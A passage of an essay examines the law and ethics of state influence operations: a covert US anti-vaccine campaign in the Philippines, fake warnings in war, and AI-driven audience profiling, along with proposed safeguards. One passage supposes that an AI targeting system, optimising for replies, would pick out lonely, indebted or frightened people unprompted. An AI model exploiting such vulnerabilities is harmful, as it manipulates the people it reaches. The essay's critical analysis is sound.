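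A private group running the network on its own would probably not be bound by Article 57. Article 51(2) can apply to a false alarm that keeps people in their cellars, but not to a false all-clear, because an all-clear threatens nobody, even though it may be more likely to get people killed.

#### A covert campaign against vaccines

The vaccine campaign was not part of an armed conflict, so the law of war did not apply to it. Congress had classed clandestine information operations as traditional military activities, which determined who in Washington had to authorise them but did not change the United States' obligations to the Philippines under international law.

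The campaign met one condition of the ban on intervention, because it concerned matters that Manila was free to decide, namely its health policy and its relations with China. It is harder to show that the campaign was coercive. If American accounts had falsely announced that vaccination centres were closed, they would have stopped the government from carrying out its programme. Instead, they told people that the vaccine was dangerous, which left the programme running but made people less willing to take part. On the traditional view this was persuasion, but on Wheatley's view it could be coercion. The planners could also say that they were trying to damage China's reputation, not to obstruct vaccination.

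The objection is clearer under human rights law. The UN committee that oversees the treaty on economic and social rights holds that states must respect the right to health in other countries, and that deliberately misrepresenting vital health information violates that right. The campaign appears to have done this. However, the United States has never ratified the treaty, which it signed, and rejects the broad view of its duties abroad.

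Anyone seeking compensation would also have to prove harm. Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024) reports that a Philippine health official told the Senate hearing there were 1,117,896 illnesses and 21,424 deaths in the third quarter of 2021, the worst of the pandemic there. The committee's chair, Imee Marcos, linked these figures to the period of the campaign. But the Delta variant drove that wave, and the Pentagon says the messages ended in August, so the figures do not measure how many people the campaign harmed. The campaign is the hardest of the three acts to excuse morally, but no court has ruled on it and the legal case is still open to dispute.

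### The ethical arguments

Supporters of influence operations argue that persuasion does less harm than force. This is a good argument for defection appeals, because a leaflet that persuades ten soldiers to go home weakens the enemy without anyone having to kill them. But the argument depends on what the army would otherwise have done. In Vietnam, Ukraine and Iran, messages mostly accompanied bombs and shells instead of replacing them. In the Philippines there was no battle to avoid, so the vaccine campaign can't be defended as a substitute for force.

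The main objection to deception is that it bypasses a person's capacity to decide. People can accept or reject an honest argument, but if they believe a lie, they act on a choice the liar has made for them. Enemy commanders have a weak complaint, since they use the same methods and expect to face them. Conscripts have a stronger one, but they might reasonably prefer being deceived to being shelled. Neither reason applies to civilians in a neutral country. They have not joined the conflict, and the deceiver has no right to use force against them, so deception cannot be justified as a substitute for force.

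Truthful messages can raise the same concern. A campaign might find people who have recently lost a child and send them accurate casualty reports on the days when they seem most distressed, because they are then least able to think clearly. A rule against lying would not prevent this, since every report would be true.

#### The duty to people who respond

Someone who persuades others to take a risk owes them more than someone who only informs them of it. In 1964 the Chieu Hoi programme attracted 4,000 Viet Cong to a province where officials had no food or medical care ready for them. The American and Israeli appeals of 2026 promised Iranians immunity but gave them no way to claim it. Senders are responsible for such failures even when the content of an appeal is lawful, because they can foresee that some people will believe it.

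At a minimum, planners should work out what will happen to people who follow a message. If those people would be arrested or killed, and planners cannot protect them, the message should at least state the risk, even though this would make many appeals less persuasive. Some people would willingly accept the danger to help overthrow a brutal government, but they need to know about it to make that choice.

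#### Damage to true warnings

ICRC (2024) notes that people in a war need to know where danger comes from and how to find shelter and help. False messages make true ones harder to trust. If an army sends 100 genuine evacuation warnings during a war and 100 identical fakes also circulate, a resident who receives one has an even chance of being in danger. With 900 fakes, the chance falls to one in ten, and many people will reasonably stay at home. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but the number of true warnings still depends on the number of attacks.

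An army that sends fake warnings makes it harder to fulfil its own duty under Article 57 to give effective warnings, because a warning is effective only if people believe it. Aid agencies and the other side's civil defence also lose credibility, though they did not send the fake warnings. Distrust spreads in a similar way in health, where doubts about one vaccine tend to extend to others.

### What automated audience analysis adds

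Most of these concerns predate computers, but audience-analysis software changes them in several ways. It needs personal data, often about people who will never receive a message. GoLaxy's 23 million household records covered practically everyone in Taiwan, while its planned list of influential people had about 4,000 names. The law of war does little to prevent such collection. The debate about civilian data is mainly about whether an enemy may delete or damage it, and copying a register does neither. Human rights law protects privacy, but the dispute about people abroad applies here too.

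Software can also pick out vulnerable people more cheaply than analysts could. An officer who proposed sending messages only to lonely or indebted people would have to defend that choice to a superior. A program that optimises for replies might select the same people without being told to, because they reply more often. The planners would still be exploiting these people's loneliness or debt, even if they never mentioned it.

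The profiles may outlast the campaign. A list of people who might desert, made for sending them messages, is also useful to secret police who want to arrest them. A list that is 70% wrong, like the one in the earlier worked example, may be good enough for sending leaflets but not for choosing whom to detain or kill. Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a profile made for persuasion could never justify an attack on its own.

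Armies may not always check an AI system's recommendations. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* (2026) describes the argument that American forces probably hit a building by mistake because they followed an AI recommendation based on outdated data without verifying it. Profiles of people go out of date faster than records of buildings, since a person can change jobs or opinions in a week.

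The last difficulty is assigning responsibility, because the rules depend on intent. Article 51(2) concerns the primary purpose of a threat, and US law bars clandestine campaigns "designed" to influence Americans. Suppose a commander uses an AI system to reduce support for the enemy, and the system targets mothers with frightening messages because those work best. The commander may not have intended to frighten them, and the software has no intentions that a court could judge. The state would still be responsible for what its forces did, but prosecutors could find it hard to convict anyone. Commanders should therefore have to answer for effects they could have foreseen and checked for, including the choice of audience.

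### Rules on military AI

AI-guided influence work has few rules of its own. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* concludes that no rule specifically addresses whether the use of AI in war is lawful, so the general law of war applies. The ICRC likewise holds that any new technology of warfare must comply with existing law, and it has called for new rules on autonomous weapons. According to Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross*, the ICRC warned in a paper revised in 2021 that AI could make information operations more dangerous to civilians.

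Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. This ban would fit influence work closely, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could therefore lawfully use a system that would be illegal for an advertising company to use.

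Article 36 of Protocol I could fill part of the gap. It requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare before adopting it. Costa Rica considers this duty binding on all states and applies it to cyber tools. A government could reasonably claim that software for sorting social media posts is an office tool and needs no review, but that claim is much weaker if the software also selects which civilians receive a message during an air raid.

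### Proposed safeguards

Officials usually offer human approval as the main safeguard, and the Pentagon says its rules require it. Its value depends on what the person approves. If an officer takes two minutes to check a message, 10,000 messages a day would require about 333 hours of work, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A command that bought AI to reduce staffing is unlikely to hire them. It could instead have officers approve the audience, the main claims and the selection rules, then check a random sample of messages. This would be less thorough than checking every message, but more honest than falsely claiming to do so.

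The reviewer's loyalties matter as much as the review procedure. Think Global Health's *US Disinformation Plan Put Geopolitics Above Global Health* observes that the diplomats who opposed the vaccine campaign were also making a geopolitical argument, about American influence in Manila. They might have supported the campaign if they had thought it would improve relations. At least one reviewer should have the job of protecting the audience and the power to reject a campaign.

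A government could exclude children, hospital patients and the families of soldiers from the audiences it targets, as the United States already excludes its own public. Such bans are easy to state but harder to enforce with software, which may not have a user's age and can reach the same people through a substitute, such as the games they play. Posts also spread beyond their intended readers. Bans on subjects are easier to check, because a reviewer can see whether a message makes a false claim about vaccines, evacuation routes or aid without knowing who will read it. Subject bans would have stopped both the vaccine posts and the false assurance at Evin if the operators had obeyed them.

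Records make it possible to investigate a campaign afterwards. They should show who approved it, what data the system used, how it chose its audience and what harm the staff expected. They should not include every profile indefinitely, because that would create another list for someone to steal. A unit could keep the selection rules and overall figures for years but delete the personal files once the campaign and any inquiry are over.

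Eventual disclosure would discourage campaigns that officials could not defend in public. Governments have some good reasons for delay, because early disclosure could expose defectors or people who helped the campaign. A fixed delay, which an outside body could extend only for specific names or methods, would deal with most of these cases. Lies about health and safety need a faster remedy. The Pentagon admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government in 2024, about three years after the posts stopped, too late to help anyone who had refused a vaccine because of them. A government that discovers such a campaign should correct the claims at once, in the same languages and through the same channels, even if that reveals who made them.
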